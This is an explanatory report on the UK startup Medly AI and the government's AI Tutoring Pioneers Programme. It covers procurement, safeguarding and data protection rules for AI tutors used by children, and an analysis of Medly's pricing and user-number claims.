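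Copying from a chatbot gets homework done, but it doesn't prepare a student for similar questions in an exam. GCSE students revising with Medly therefore have a good reason to want explanations rather than answers. But the Turkish pupils also had an exam coming, and many of them still used GPT-4 as a crutch.

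## Why did the government hire Medly and seven others?

The UK government wants AI tutors for pupils in England whose families can't afford private tuition, and it hired Medly and seven other organisations to help work out what a good one should do. Each receives £300,000 to develop its existing product with a few schools until 31 March 2027. The government is paying for research and a shared quality standard, so Medly would have to win a separate contract to supply schools across the country.

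### From announcement to contracts

Ministers announced the plan on 26 January 2026. The UK government's *450,000 disadvantaged pupils could benefit from AI tutoring tools* promises to make the tools available to schools by the end of 2027 and points to the gap in GCSE results. In *DfE’s AI tutoring plan prompt calls for more research*, Chantler-Hicks (2026) reports that 25.6% of disadvantaged pupils got at least a grade 5 in both English and maths in 2024–25, compared with 52.8% of other pupils.

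The Department for Education (DfE) consulted companies in February. Its consultation notice, *AI Tutoring Tools for Education* (2026), gave an estimated budget of £1.5 million before VAT and a contract of almost two years. When bidding opened, the budget had risen to £2.4 million, but the work was to last only about nine months.

The government invited bids on 16 April. The UK government's *Edtech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools* asked for tools for Years 9 and 10 (pupils aged 13 to 15) in English, maths, science and modern foreign languages. Companies had less than three weeks to register their interest, and officials also approached some of them directly. The Next Web reported 53 bids for the eight places.

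Kenney, in *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE*, listed the winners in June:

- Google
- Pearson, which owns the exam board Edexcel
- Eedi, the maths platform
- ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices
- Flint
- Learn Anything Education
- Medly AI
- Zero Gravity, which mentors state-school students

Google dropped out within weeks and PA Consulting took its place, while the other seven winners stayed. *Google no longer helping government develop AI tutoring tools for schools* (Kenney, 2026) quoted the government as saying it would be wrong to offer one supplier "different, more preferable terms". This suggests Google wanted changes to the contract, but the company didn't reply to Kenney's questions.

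Some coverage, such as Computer Weekly's *Six companies selected as AI tutoring development partners*, names only six companies. When the government publicised the winners in late June, it highlighted the British winners and left out Google and Flint. Pearson is working with the American AI company Anthropic, so even the British group depends partly on foreign technology.

Ministers say the tools could help up to 450,000 disadvantaged pupils a year. In January that figure covered Years 9 to 11. In April the programme dropped Year 11, but the figure stayed the same. An English year group has roughly 600,000 state-school pupils, and about a quarter of pupils qualify for free school meals. That makes about 300,000 disadvantaged pupils in two year groups and 450,000 in three, so the figure probably refers to Years 9 to 11. It counts every pupil who could use a tutor, including many who won't.

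### What the £2.4 million buys

Reports give the value of each contract as £300,000 or £360,000, and the total as £2.4 million or £2.88 million. The higher figures include VAT at 20%:

8 × £300,000 = £2.4 million

£2.4 million × 1.2 = £2.88 million

Stotles' *AI Tutoring Tools Pioneer Programme*, a copy of the award notice, has the lower total, and Kenney reported the higher one.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) hired the eight suppliers to help design a common standard for AI tutoring tools and start developing prototypes that meet it. According to its tender notice, *AI Tutoring Tools Pioneer Programme*, DSIT believed that none of the many existing tutoring products met its full specification, that few could provide complete tutoring, and that companies published little of the research behind them. If the government later wants to buy tutors for schools, it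 will run a separate procurement.

According to DSIT's award notice, the department and its Incubator for AI (i.AI), a government team that builds AI tools, own the standard and the information that suppliers and schools share during the work. They will publish the useful parts in an online "Reading Room" on the DfE's Content Store, a library of teaching materials for AI developers. Each supplier owns the new intellectual property in its own prototype.

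If Medly and its schools discovered that pupils stop reading hints longer than two sentences, any rival could learn this from the Reading Room, including the 45 losing bidders. Medly wouldn't have to hand over the software it built in response. This is a sensible way to spend public money, because other companies won't need to repeat the research. The eight suppliers still have an advantage, because they see the findings first and are helping to write a standard that may later determine whose products schools can buy.

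The Procurement Act 2023, the law on how public bodies buy things, has an exemption for research and development. DSIT used this exemption, which let it run a less formal competition and publish less information than usual. The public therefore knows who won and how much the winners receive, but not what Medly has to deliver by each date.

Medly has a research contract under a DSIT programme, and the government gets the standard in return. The payments include VAT, which businesses charge when they sell a service. A true grant, for which the funder gets nothing in return, normally falls outside VAT. Some reports still call the money a grant, and DSIT itself referred to a "portfolio of grants" in the tender notice. Some also describe the programme as the DfE's, which may be because the DfE announced the plan, consulted the companies and acts as DSIT's delivery partner.

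### Why bidders needed schools

Every bidder had to apply with three or four state schools in England. According to DSIT, at least three of the schools needed an above-average share of pupils eligible for free school meals (more than 25.7%). Each bidder's schools also needed at least 500 pupils in Years 9 and 10 between them. Across the eight suppliers, at least 4,000 pupils could therefore take part, though DSIT didn't require all of them to use the software.

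The rule makes sense because the programme aims to help disadvantaged pupils. A company that develops its tutor only with affluent pupils may not notice that some children share a phone with a sibling, or that its explanations are too hard for weak readers. At most one partner school could be selective, so Medly couldn't rely on grammar schools like the one where it first tried its software.

But the schools are unlikely to be typical of those where poor pupils struggle most. They needed satisfactory Ofsted inspection results and no unresolved safeguarding problems with the DfE. A tutor that works in a well-run school with a keen head teacher may do worse elsewhere. DSIT allowed for this by planning to add schools from September 2026, including some in poorer areas or with weaker technology, but only "as needed".

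### How far is this from Medly's main business?

Medly mostly sells exam revision to individual students and their families. The government is asking for something quite different:

| | Pioneers Programme | Medly's main business |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils | Years 9 and 10, especially disadvantaged pupils | Students preparing for GCSEs and A-levels |
| Subjects | English, maths, science, modern foreign languages | Nine main subjects in late 2025, none of them a language |
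| Purpose | Supporting what pupils learn in lessons | Preparing for exams |
| Supervision | Teachers supervise the testing | Students usually work alone |
| Who pays | Government | Students or parents |

The government dropped Year 11, the pupils for whom Medly's product is most useful because they are about to sit their GCSEs. The company's marking and practice questions will still help many Year 10 pupils, who have usually started their GCSE courses. Year 9 pupils may need more explanation of basic ideas and less practice at gaining marks.

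DSIT wanted companies with a mature product that secondary-age pupils were already using. Its examples included AI feedback on pupils' work, chatbots that answer questions about the curriculum, and systems that track progress. Medly's app does all three. Medly's lack of a standard product for schools was a weakness, because the government wants tutors to give teachers clear information about who is struggling and with what. The contract pays Medly to work on that problem with teachers, and this work may be worth more to the company than the £300,000.

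It isn't clear how closely teachers will supervise the finished tools. Susan Acland-Hood, the DfE's most senior civil servant, told MPs that the plan was about "out-of-classroom things, such as homework support", Kenney reported. Such support is much closer to what Medly already sells, but no teacher would be present.

### Benchmarks and school trials

The government is also developing national benchmarks, which are sets of test situations for the AI models behind the tutors. Hundreds of teachers are helping to write example classroom conversations and the criteria for scoring a model's replies. A test might include a message from a pupil who has confused two ideas in physics, or from one who mentions being hurt at home.

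In January, ministers said the benchmarks would give parents and teachers confidence in AI tools. i.AI has since described a narrower purpose on its web page *AI Classroom Tutors*. It said the benchmarks would check that models meet minimum standards before school trials, but weren't yet meant to show schools which tools are suitable. In July 2026 the project was still in "discovery", the government's first stage of research, although suppliers were due to start testing tools in schools that summer, so some pupils may have used the tools before the benchmarks existed. Suppliers did have to meet the DfE's existing safety standards.

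Benchmarks can compare new models quickly, since running a set of test conversations takes hours and a school trial takes months. But they can't measure whether pupils learn. A model might reply well to prepared messages and still bore a 14-year-old within a week. Medly's product also depends on its question bank, mark schemes and instructions, so a good score for one of its underlying models would be weak evidence of how well the whole tutor works.

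A separate contract could easily be mistaken for this one because it is also worth £300,000. It pays a consultancy to write national standards for how teachers should use AI, according to Tes' *DfE awards £300K contract for school AI benchmarks* (2026).

i.AI plans to measure learning through trials in schools, some of them run through the DfE's EdTech Testbed. According to the UK government's *AI in education*, the DfE launched the Testbed in May 2025 so that schools could test technology and share evidence of its effects on pupils' results and teachers' workload. Ministers have since promised £23 million to expand it to more than 1,000 schools and colleges. The Pioneers must also report on their tools' impact at the end of the pilot, but they have an interest in a good result, so the independent trials will be more convincing.

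The contracts end in March 2027, and ministers want tools in schools by the end of that year, which would give officials about nine months to study the results, settle the standard and buy the tools. Pupils in Year 10 during the pilot won't take most of their GCSEs until summer 2028, so the government will have to decide before it knows whether the tutors raised anyone's grades. It could use shorter tests, which can show whether pupils have learned a topic but not whether the gain lasts.

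### The last national tutoring scheme

The government has tried to provide tutors for poorer pupils before. Its National Tutoring Programme subsidised human tutoring in English state schools from autumn 2020 to summer 2024 to help pupils catch up after the Covid closures. The programme cost roughly £1 billion, about 400 times as much as the Pioneers contracts, though that money paid for actual tutoring.

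The National Foundation for Educational Research evaluated the programme and found small gains at best. In the first year, many disadvantaged pupils in the schools it studied received no tutoring, which would have hidden much of the benefit to those who did. Ministers justify the AI scheme partly with the five-month average for one-to-one tuition, but even human tutoring had much less effect when the government tried to provide it nationally.

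The subsidy fell from about three-quarters of the cost of tutoring in 2021–22 to half in the final year. After that, schools had to pay for tutors entirely from their ordinary budgets, including the extra money they receive for disadvantaged pupils.

Cost is probably a large part of AI's appeal. In 2021–22 the government allowed about £18 per pupil for each hour of tutoring. At that price, a 15-hour course for 450,000 pupils would cost:

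450,000 × 15 × £18 = £121.5 million

An AI tutor should cost far less per hour than a human one, since marking an exam paper with an LLM costs pennies. But schools may need to buy devices and train staff, and the government hasn't published an estimate of what a national service would cost.

### What critics say

The Tutors' Association, which represents more than 1,500 individual tutors, objects most strongly to children using AI without an educator. Carl Morris, its vice-president, told Kenney that designing a product with teachers isn't the same as having a teacher involved when a child uses it. John Nichols, its president, added that one teacher can't read every conversation in a class, and asked what would happen if a child told the software about abuse.

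The association's members would compete with free AI tutors, so they have a financial reason to object. But they are right about supervision. In Eedi's 2025 trial, a teacher had to approve each of the AI's messages. A teacher with 30 pupils couldn't check every message. If the government wants the same level of checking, it will have to pay many more people, which would cancel out much of the saving.

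The DfE replies that the tools will complement teachers and that it will test them under supervision before any wider release. Acland-Hood told MPs that the government didn't expect robots to replace education and that officials would evaluate the products carefully. "If it does not work, we will not do it," she said. This is a reasonable answer to the worry about testing, but it doesn't cover who will supervise pupils when they do homework with an AI tutor in 2028.

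The association is also concerned that the scheme targets disadvantaged pupils, and wants smaller tests before a national launch. If the tools are bad, the children with the least other help will lose the most time. But the government has to test a tutor on poor pupils to find out whether it helps them. The Pioneers' schools also teach pupils who aren't poor. In a school just above the 25.7% threshold, nearly three-quarters of pupils don't qualify for free meals. Starting with a few dozen schools partly meets the association's request for smaller tests.

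Teachers are sceptical too. Only 14% of National Education Union (NEU) members surveyed in English state schools supported the AI tutoring policy, while 49% opposed it and 36% had no opinion, according to Kenney in *DfE invites bids from AI tutoring pilot partners*. Opponents worried that AI would weaken pupils' relationships with teachers, argued that disadvantaged pupils needed help in person, and saw the policy as a way to avoid giving schools more money. The teachers surveyed don't seem to reject AI in general, because 76% used it for their own work, up from 53% a year earlier.

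Daniel Kebede, the union's general secretary, said teachers were "far from convinced that AI tutors are a magic bullet" for disadvantaged students. The DfE hasn't claimed that they are, but it invites that criticism by comparing them with human tuition. Becky Francis, chief executive of the Education Endowment Foundation, whose research the DfE cited, told Chantler-Hicks that the evidence on AI tutoring was "in its infancy". She and the charity Action Tutoring support building that evidence. Acland-Hood called the early results "quite promising", which fairly describes the better trials, most of which kept a teacher closely involved.

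Ben Williamson, who researches education technology, objects that officials assume prototypes will lead to pilots and then to a standard tutor for the whole country, without a wider public debate about whether people want one (Downes, 2026, *Prototype testing, scaling, and standardizing AI tutors in schools*). The published timetable supports part of this criticism, since ministers set a date for national availability before they had chosen the companies. Acland-Hood's promise to stop if the tools don't work will mean more if officials say in advance what result would make them stop.

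### Progress since August 2026

Neither Medly nor the government appears to have published any results from the programme or a draft of the standard by early December, which isn't surprising less than halfway through a school year. So Medly's selection is still evidence only that officials liked its bid.

Kenney reported that Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, dissolved DSIT in July, and that it was unclear at the time whether the DfE or the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade would run the programme. Lucy Powell also became education secretary that month, according to *Powell's first education questions* (Whittaker, 2026). The contracts still bind the government after the reorganisation, but the new ministers could change the plans for a national launch.

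On 1 December, Tes' *AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths* (2026) reported a study in which an AI tool struggled to give pupils high-quality feedback, and researchers warned that the evidence for AI tutors was lacking. This is another reason to test each of the eight Pioneers' products separately, though one tool's poor performance doesn't show that the Pioneers will fail.

In November, the Education Endowment Foundation began recruiting schools for three randomised trials of AI with pupils in Years 9 and 10, the same year groups as the Pioneers. According to the foundation's *EEF launches three landmark studies*, one will test Google's Guided Learning for maths homework over six weeks in up to 51 schools. Another will compare guided AI, ordinary AI and no AI for GCSE science revision in up to 63 schools, and pupils will take a test without help one to two weeks later.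 The third will study how well pupils judge when to leave a task to AI. None will test Medly, but the science trial is unusually close to what its customers do. The trials will run in spring and summer 2027, mostly after the Pioneers' contracts end.

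## Which rules protect children who use an AI tutor?

The rules depend mostly on who set up the account. A school that supplies the tutor has to follow national safeguarding guidance, and the Department for Education (DfE) expects the software to alert a named member of staff when a pupil may be in danger. If a teenager or parent signs up at home, data protection law still applies, but the company doesn't have to alert anyone. Medly sells mainly to families, so most of its users probably signed up at home.

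| | A school supplies the tutor | A family signs up at home |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides how to use the pupil's data | Usually the school, with the company following its instructions | The company |
| Who has safeguarding duties | The school | No equivalent body; the company sets its own policy |
| DfE product safety standards | Guidance for suppliers, compulsory in the Pioneers Programme | Don't apply |
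| UK data protection law | Applies | Applies |
| Online Safety Act | Depends on the software's features | Depends on the software's features |

Where the pupil uses the tutor matters much less. The DfE wants a school account to have the same protections on a pupil's own phone as on a school computer, so they should still work when the pupil does homework at home. A family subscription doesn't come with these protections, even if a teacher suggested it. One parent wrote in a review on Medly AI's website that their daughter's English teacher had recommended the app. Such a recommendation may reassure parents, but it doesn't connect the app to anyone at the school.

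### What do the DfE's standards ask for?

The DfE's product safety standards, *Generative AI*, are guidance for companies that supply schools and colleges in England. The current version dates from 19 January 2026. A supplier doesn't break the law just by ignoring them, although some of the standards restate legal duties.

Schools have good reason to insist on the standards anyway. The DfE's training for staff, *Safe use of generative AI in education module 3* (2025), says to "always follow" them. Schools must also obey the statutory safeguarding guidance, whose latest edition took effect on 1 September 2026. According to SWGfL's *Keeping Children Safe in Education 2026*, that edition has new material on AI and requires schools to review their filtering and monitoring every year.

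The eight Pioneers must meet the standards to take part, so Medly has to meet them in the tool it develops with its partner schools, but not in the one it sells to families.

An AI tutor should block harmful content throughout a conversation, including in images, misspelled words and other languages. Medly would also need to check handwriting. The software should log what pupils type and its replies. Before a school can start using it, the supplier should confirm the contact details of the designated safeguarding lead, the senior member of staff responsible for child protection.

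To protect pupils' thinking skills, an AI tutor shouldn't give final answers, full solutions or complete worked examples by default. It should start with hints and show a full solution only after the pupil has made a genuine attempt. It should also tell teachers when pupils rely on it instead of thinking for themselves, for example by pasting in text or clicking a button to reveal the solution.

This rule fits the Turkish trial, in which pupils with unrestricted GPT-4 did worse in the exam. But it is probably too strict for beginners, who often learn more from a complete worked example, as Kalyuga and colleagues found. The standards allow exceptions in specific cases, but the only one they mention is reviewing prior knowledge, which doesn't help a pupil who is new to a topic.

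To prevent emotional dependence, a tutor shouldn't claim feelings, use a human-like character or say "I think", except in a short role-play with a teaching purpose. It should encourage breaks and enforce a time limit that only a teacher or administrator can reset. A reviewer on Medly AI's website praises the chat for having no time limit. That may well help a student revising for an exam, but a school version would have to add one.

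The software should also monitor for signs of distress, such as messages about self-harm or a sudden increase in night-time use. Late-night revision is common before exams, so night-time use alone will cause many false alarms. A drawback of monitoring is that the software has to record more about pupils' feelings to detect when they are becoming attached to it. The standards try to limit this by calling for reports that describe the level of emotional engagement without revealing the messages.

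The rules ban manipulative tactics, including flattery, unjustified confidence, guilt, peer pressure and designs that steer users towards paid options. Completion badges are acceptable. Suppliers also shouldn't exaggerate what their tools achieve, and should support their claims with "robust and transparent evidence". Medly's survey figure of 74% wouldn't meet that standard as published.

### What does data protection law require?

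The UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, applies to both school and family accounts. A company needs a lawful reason to use personal data, and it has to explain that use in language a child can understand. If the processing is likely to be high-risk, the company must assess the risks beforehand.

Consent is only one lawful reason for using a child's data. The DfE's standards cite the view of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, that "legitimate interest" is the more likely basis for generative AI products that children use. Under this basis, a company can use data it needs for a genuine purpose, provided the child's interests don't outweigh that purpose. It can therefore store a pupil's answers to an AI tutor without asking a parent first.

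Where a company does rely on consent, children can give it themselves online from the age of 13. Ministers can now set that age anywhere from 13 to 16, according to Mondaq's *Online safety regime extended by Childrens Wellbeing and Schools Act*. Pupils start Year 11 at 15, so if the age rose to 16, Medly would need permission from the parents of many GCSE students whenever it relied on consent.

The ICO's children's code explains how data protection law applies to online services that under-18s are likely to use. The ICO takes the code into account when deciding whether a company has complied with the law, though the code isn't a separate law. Under the code, companies should put children's interests first, collect as little data as they can, choose private settings by default and let children know when someone is monitoring them. The code may not apply directly when a school supplies the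 software and the company only follows the school's instructions. Under the DfE's standards, suppliers should comply with the code where it applies.

Profiling should normally be off unless the company has a compelling reason to turn it on. A tutor has such a reason to track a pupil's weak topics, because the pupil signed up for that. Profiling a 14-year-old for advertising is much harder to justify.

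Medly AI's *Cookie Policy*, dated July 2025, lists advertising trackers from TikTok, Snapchat and Meta. The trackers record what visitors do on Medly's site so those companies can measure and target adverts, and one Snapchat identifier lasts 13 months. This version of the policy comes from a development copy of the website, so the live policy may differ.

Medly says users can accept or reject most kinds of cookies and change their minds later. That may be enough under the cookie rules, which require consent for advertising trackers. Compliance with the children's code depends on whether the trackers stay off until a child agrees and whether refusing is as easy as accepting.

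Medly also says that its service is for people aged 13 and over and that it doesn't knowingly profile anyone younger. But the children's code protects everyone under 18, so this promise leaves out nearly all the children who use Medly. Medly AI's App Store listing rates the app 4+. Apple's ratings describe an app's content, not its intended users, so the rating doesn't necessarily contradict Medly's age limit, but a parent who blocks apps by age rating won't keep a younger child off Medly. According to the same listing, the app may use identifiers to track people across other companies' apps and websites.

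Schools don't always choose more private products. The London School of Economics publicised a child-rights audit of five AI tools that schools and students use. One of them, MagicSchool AI, switched on tracking cookies by default for users as young as 12, and the companies behind those cookies included advertisers from adult websites. A school that buys an AI tutor should therefore check the trackers itself rather than rely on marketing that calls the product safe.

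### Does the Online Safety Act cover a tutor?

The Online Safety Act 2023 probably doesn't cover a tutor like Medly's, in which one pupil talks privately with the software. Ofcom, the regulator that enforces the Act, says in *AI chatbots and online regulation* that the Act covers services where users share content with each other, services that search more than one website or database, and services that publish pornography. The Act covers a chatbot only if it fits one of these descriptions or is part of a service that does.

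Medly would probably have to assess the risks to children and protect them from harmful content if it added a feature that let pupils share their notes with each other or let the tutor search the live web. The Act may place no duties on a company that sells a tutor specifically to teenagers, even though it places duties on the provider of a general chatbot that searches the web.

Parliament passed two laws in April 2026 that could close some of the gap. In *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws*, Stephenson Harwood expects ministers to use both to extend the Online Safety Act. One, the Crime and Policing Act, makes it a crime to provide a chatbot that generates certain prohibited content, and lets ministers write rules on illegal AI-generated content, according to Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026*. But rules about illegal content wouldn't prevent a tutor from giving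 a child dangerous advice that is legal, for example by encouraging a stressed pupil to skip meals.

The plans ministers have announced so far mostly concern products other than AI tutors. The law firm CMS (2026) reported in June that the government would bar under-18s from chatbots that mainly offer sexual or romantic role-play, and would require other chat apps to restrict "intimate functionalities", of which a maths tutor has few.

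The government also plans to ban under-16s from social media in spring 2027, and promised to put the first regulations before Parliament by the end of 2026. *Fact sheet* (2026), from DCMS, the department responsible for digital policy, says ministers don't intend the ban to cover "dedicated educational platforms". The ban will probably affect Medly mainly in its marketing, because the platforms due to be covered include TikTok, Snapchat and Instagram, and most Year 10 pupils and many in Year 11 are under 16.

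### A pupil tells the tutor at midnight about being harmed

Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) reported in November that both children and adults were turning to chatbots for companionship. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* put the share at 9% among users aged 8 to 17. Fewer will confide in a revision app, but a company whose app has hundreds of thousands of users should expect that some will.

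Suppose a 15-year-old is revising physics at midnight and types that someone at home is hitting them.

If a pupil's messages on a school account raise concern, software that meets the Department for Education's standards replies supportively, directs the pupil to human help and never suggests keeping the matter secret. It also alerts the school's designated safeguarding lead (DSL). Third Space Learning says in *AI tutoring and safeguarding* that a safeguarding concern raised with its maths tutor, Skye, triggers an immediate alert, which the company reviews in "near-live time" before passing it to the DSL. It says general distress goes into a report for review at the end of the day.

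If an alert arrives at night, the school's designated safeguarding lead (DSL) is probably asleep. The standards call for high-risk alerts within "an agreed timescale" but don't specify one, so the school may not read the message until morning. During the Easter holidays, when many pupils revise hardest, the message could go unread for days unless the school has arranged cover. Once the DSL reads it, the school must follow statutory safeguarding guidance, which can mean contacting children's social care or the police.

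If a child tells the tutor something worrying on a family account, probably nobody is alerted. The software has no designated safeguarding lead (DSL) to contact, and neither data protection law nor the Online Safety Act requires a private one-to-one tutor to report what the child said. The child may still get a good reply, because the big AI companies train their models to suggest a helpline or a trusted adult. But if the child then closes the app, adults may never find out.

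Alerting the parents automatically isn't safe, since a parent may be the one causing the harm. Medly could contact the police or social services instead. Data protection law wouldn't prevent this, as it has a specific provision for safeguarding children. But the company would need trained staff to read alerts at night, and it might have only an email address to identify the child.

False alarms are another difficulty, particularly in English. In a creative-writing answer printed in Fox and colleagues' marking paper, an unexpected visitor knocks at the door, steps into the dark and whispers a threat. Software that reacts to frightening words would flag that story, but if it ignored all fiction, it could miss a child who is describing their own life.

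The questions and answers on Medly AI's homepage in December 2025 covered exam boards, study modes and cancelling a subscription, but not what the tutor does in an emergency. The company may have a procedure that it doesn't advertise. Under the DfE's standards, school suppliers should publish a mental health crisis protocol, and Medly could publish one for families too. Until it does, it is safer for parents to assume that the app won't alert anyone if a child is in crisis.

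### Who can use a pupil's answers?

The UK government has promised that pupils' work in the Pioneers Programme won't be used to train AI models without parental permission, and that nobody will share identifiable pupil data publicly. The promise doesn't cover the answers that Medly's own customers write at home.

Medly has already published some student work. Fox and colleagues released part of their set of mock-exam answers on GitHub, a website for sharing code and data. In their paper, they also printed extracts from the essay and a picture of one student's handwritten maths. They don't say whether the students or their parents agreed to this, how Medly removed identifying details or whether an ethics committee reviewed the project. Medly may have obtained permission through its terms of use, and the two printed examples don't name the students.

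Removing names protects some answers better than others. The answer "42" contains no personal details, but an essay might mention a sister's illness or the name of a school, and a classmate might recognise someone's handwriting. The EU's highest court ruled in 2017, in a case about a trainee accountant named Peter Nowak, that a candidate's written exam answers can be personal data. Data protection law stops applying once nobody can reasonably identify the writer.

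Students normally own the copyright in what they write, so a company needs permission to publish a whole essay even if it is anonymous. The DfE's standards require a parent's permission before a company uses the work of a student under 18 commercially, such as to train models or improve a product. This is stricter than the data protection rule, under which a 13-year-old can consent alone. Medly must follow the DfE requirement in the Pioneers Programme, but not when it uses answers from family accounts.

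Fox and colleagues used the answers to test models, not to train them. Testing is less intrusive because the model doesn't learn from the student's writing. But once the answers are public, any company can download them and train on them, and Medly can't recall the copies if a student later objects. Medly also wants to build its own marking models, and its customers' answers would be the obvious training material. A separate opt-in for research and training, with a parent's agreement for under-18s, would give families at home the same choice the government has promised pupils in its programme.

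## Could an AI tutor reach every UK exam student?

An AI tutor could reach most UK exam students if schools or the government paid for it, but one that families subscribe to probably never will. Medly costs far less than a human tutor, but its regular users are still a small minority of the students who take GCSEs and A-levels. It also doesn't seem to cover Scottish exams. The phrase "every UK exam student" comes from The Next Web's headline, not from the company, though Jung said that Medly "gives every child access to a 24/7 personal tutor".

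### Who has a private tutor now?

Jung also said that "almost a third" of 11- to 16-year-olds receive private tutoring. The figure almost certainly comes from the Sutton Trust, a charity that campaigns for social mobility and has surveyed pupils about tutoring since 2005. In its *Private Tutoring 2026* (2026), 29% of pupils aged 11 to 17 said they had received private tuition at some point. Only 11% had received any so far in 2025, when they were surveyed, and 13% had in 2024.

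An earlier edition fits Jung's age range better. According to the Sutton Trust's *New data shows large inequalities in use of private tutoring*, in 2022, 30% of 11- to 16-year-olds had had a tutor at some point. Both figures include pupils who had a few lessons in Year 7 and none since, so "almost a third receive" tutoring overstates the share in any one year, which is closer to one in eight.

Tutoring is much more common in the exam year. In the 2025 survey, the rate was 25% in Year 11 and 10% in Year 10. These figures must be for recent tutoring, because 29% of all pupils had ever had a tutor, and the highest rate for any year group couldn't be lower than the overall rate if both measured the same thing.

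| Pupils | Ever had private tutoring |
|---|---|
| Best-off households | 30% |
| Worst-off households | 23% |
| London | 45% |
| Rest of England | 27% |
| Wales | 24% |
| Urban areas | 33% |
| Rural areas | 19% |
| Black pupils | 64% |
| Asian pupils | 50% |
| White pupils | 20% |

The income gap is only seven points, which is smaller than the founders' story suggests, but the survey probably understates it. Ipsos, which ran the fieldwork, interviewed pupils at state schools in England and Wales and left out independent schools, where the richest families are. The "ever" figure also counts two years of weekly tutoring the same as a handful of lessons before a mock.

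Still, money isn't the only factor in who gets a tutor. In deprived areas, 65% of Black pupils had been tutored, compared with 10% of White pupils. Among the best-off state pupils, 70% had never had a tutor, though many of their parents could presumably have paid for one. A cheap AI tutor should appeal to families who want tutoring and can't afford it, but it may not interest the larger number who have never looked for a tutor.

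### Does Medly really cost 5% as much as a tutor?

In December 2025, Medly AI charged £24.99 a month, or £150 for access until 31 July 2026. In May 2026, MyEdSpace (2026), a rival that sells live online classes, listed the same monthly price for Medly and a new one-off price of £200 for access until the end of the 2026–27 school year. Medly may have changed its prices since then.

The company's claim to cost 5% as much as private tuition compares one month of Medly, at £25, with ten hours of a human tutor at £50 an hour:

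£25 ÷ £500 = 5%

The hourly rate is reasonable. Third Space Learning's *DFE Backs AI Tutoring To Close The Attainment Gap* (2026) says private tutors typically charge £45 or more per session. The ten hours are harder to justify, because a family with a weekly tutor buys about four hours a month. The result depends entirely on how much a student uses the app:

| Time on Medly | Hours a month | Cost per hour | Compared with £50 |
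|---|---|---|---|
| One hour a week | 4 | £6.25 | 12.5% |
| Medly's own comparison | 10 | £2.50 | 5% |
| One hour a day | 30 | £0.83 | 1.7% |

So 5% is about right for a fairly keen student and too high for a very keen one. It also compares only prices, and a student may learn less from an hour with an app than from an hour with a person. But one Medly subscription covers nine main subjects, while most human tutors teach one or two.

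Besides private one-to-one tuition, students can take live group classes with human teachers. MyEdSpace's classes start at £5 an hour, so £25 would buy up to five hours. Students can ask questions but don't use cameras or microphones, which makes the classes closer to lectures than to tutoring.

A student who bought Medly's £150 pass in December 2025 saved about 25% at most, rather than the advertised 50%. The website compared the price with £300, which is about what twelve months would cost at the monthly rate, but the pass had fewer than eight months left. Eight monthly payments come to £199.92, and a student who would have cancelled after the last exam in June saved even less. A family that couldn't afford £150 at once would have paid up to a third more by paying monthly.

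Waiting to sign up cost even less. Tutopiya's *AI Buddy vs Medly AI*, a comparison by another rival, mentions a Medly offer of £80 until 31 July 2026, presumably for students who signed up late. Someone who only wants help from April to June could also pay for three single months, about £75.

### What do students get for free?

Medly has a free version, which according to Tutopiya includes unlimited textbooks and Learn Mode, with a daily cap on the AI features. The national mock exams are free too. In early 2025, London TechWatch described a free "lite" mobile app, which Samra compared to Duolingo, the language-learning game.

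This is a useful amount of free material, but the cap limits the marking of written answers and the chat about them, which are the features that make Medly a tutor. A student can learn from a free mock that their chemistry is weak, then run out of help with it for the day. The spring 2025 mocks also covered only the AQA and Edexcel exam boards and excluded history and geography. Save My Exams, a revision site with more than three million users, offers examiner-written mocks in 27 courses but charges for them.

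Tutopiya also mentions a bursary for 50 students a month who can't afford a subscription. If Medly chooses 50 new students every month, that makes 600 a year. England has about 150,000 disadvantaged pupils in each school year group, so even if every bursary went to a disadvantaged Year 11 pupil, it would reach only 0.4% of them. That is too few to noticeably narrow the gap in access, though the bursary may matter a lot to the students who get it.

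### How many students use Medly?

Medly's count of its users rose from more than 30,000 in February 2025 to more than 200,000 that December and more than 400,000 in August 2026. The Next Web pointed out that the last figure, which covers only the UK, "sits awkwardly" beside the "300,000+ students" on Medly's website. The simplest explanation is that the website was out of date.

The reported growth rate is odder, because it conflicts with Medly's earlier user count. Salivio reported that the user base had grown by almost 600% "since launch". That is roughly a sevenfold increase, so Medly would have launched with about 57,000 users. But that is nearly twice as many as it had in February 2025, when it had been running since 2023. The 600% probably covers a shorter period, such as a year.

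All these totals seem to count everyone who ever signed up, including students who finished their exams in 2025, students who tried the app once, and possibly people with two accounts. Tutopiya, a competitor, gives a more useful number on its marketing page, 90,000 monthly active users when the total was 300,000. That number is plausible, and a competitor has little reason to exaggerate it.

Medly's own figures also point to a much smaller active group. According to the company, students preparing for exams spend about an hour a day on the app on average, and users exchange nearly a million messages a day with the tutor. If all 400,000 users were studying every day, each would account for:

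1,000,000 ÷ 400,000 = 2.5 messages a day

"Exchanged" suggests that the count includes the tutor's replies, so it works out to roughly one question and one answer per hour of tutoring. A student who spends the hour writing essays might ask only one question, but 400,000 students would not, and many of them no longer have exams to take.

The number of students studying on a given day depends on how many messages each sends in an hour of study, which Medly hasn't published. At 10 messages each, a million messages would come from 100,000 students, at 20 from 50,000, and at 40 from 25,000. Medly's figure of an hour a day therefore probably applies to tens of thousands of students, most likely during the exam season, since Medly gave the figure in August, after the summer exams.

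Many users evidently stop using the tutor within weeks. In early 2025 Samra told London TechWatch that Medly's "W6 retention" was 45%, which normally means that 45% of new users were still active in their sixth week.

### How many students could use it?

In summer 2026, 1,130,316 students in England, Wales and Northern Ireland took GCSEs, according to JCQ (2026), the body that represents the main exam boards. This is more than the 787,135 people aged 16 because it includes older students resitting and younger ones taking a subject early. JCQ also counted 349,917 students taking A-levels. The two groups add up to about 1.48 million, but some people are in both.

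Medly's 400,000 users would be 27% of that total, but this overstates its reach because it has been signing up users since before the 2025 exams. About 2.9 million students took GCSEs or A-levels across the two summers, counting those who sat exams in both years twice, and Medly's users would be about 14% of that number. Some of those users will be Year 10 pupils or university students. Its 90,000 monthly users are equivalent to about 6% of one summer's candidates.

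Human tutors probably still reach more exam students than Medly does. If a quarter of Year 11 pupils have a private tutor, that is about 150,000 pupils in English state schools alone.

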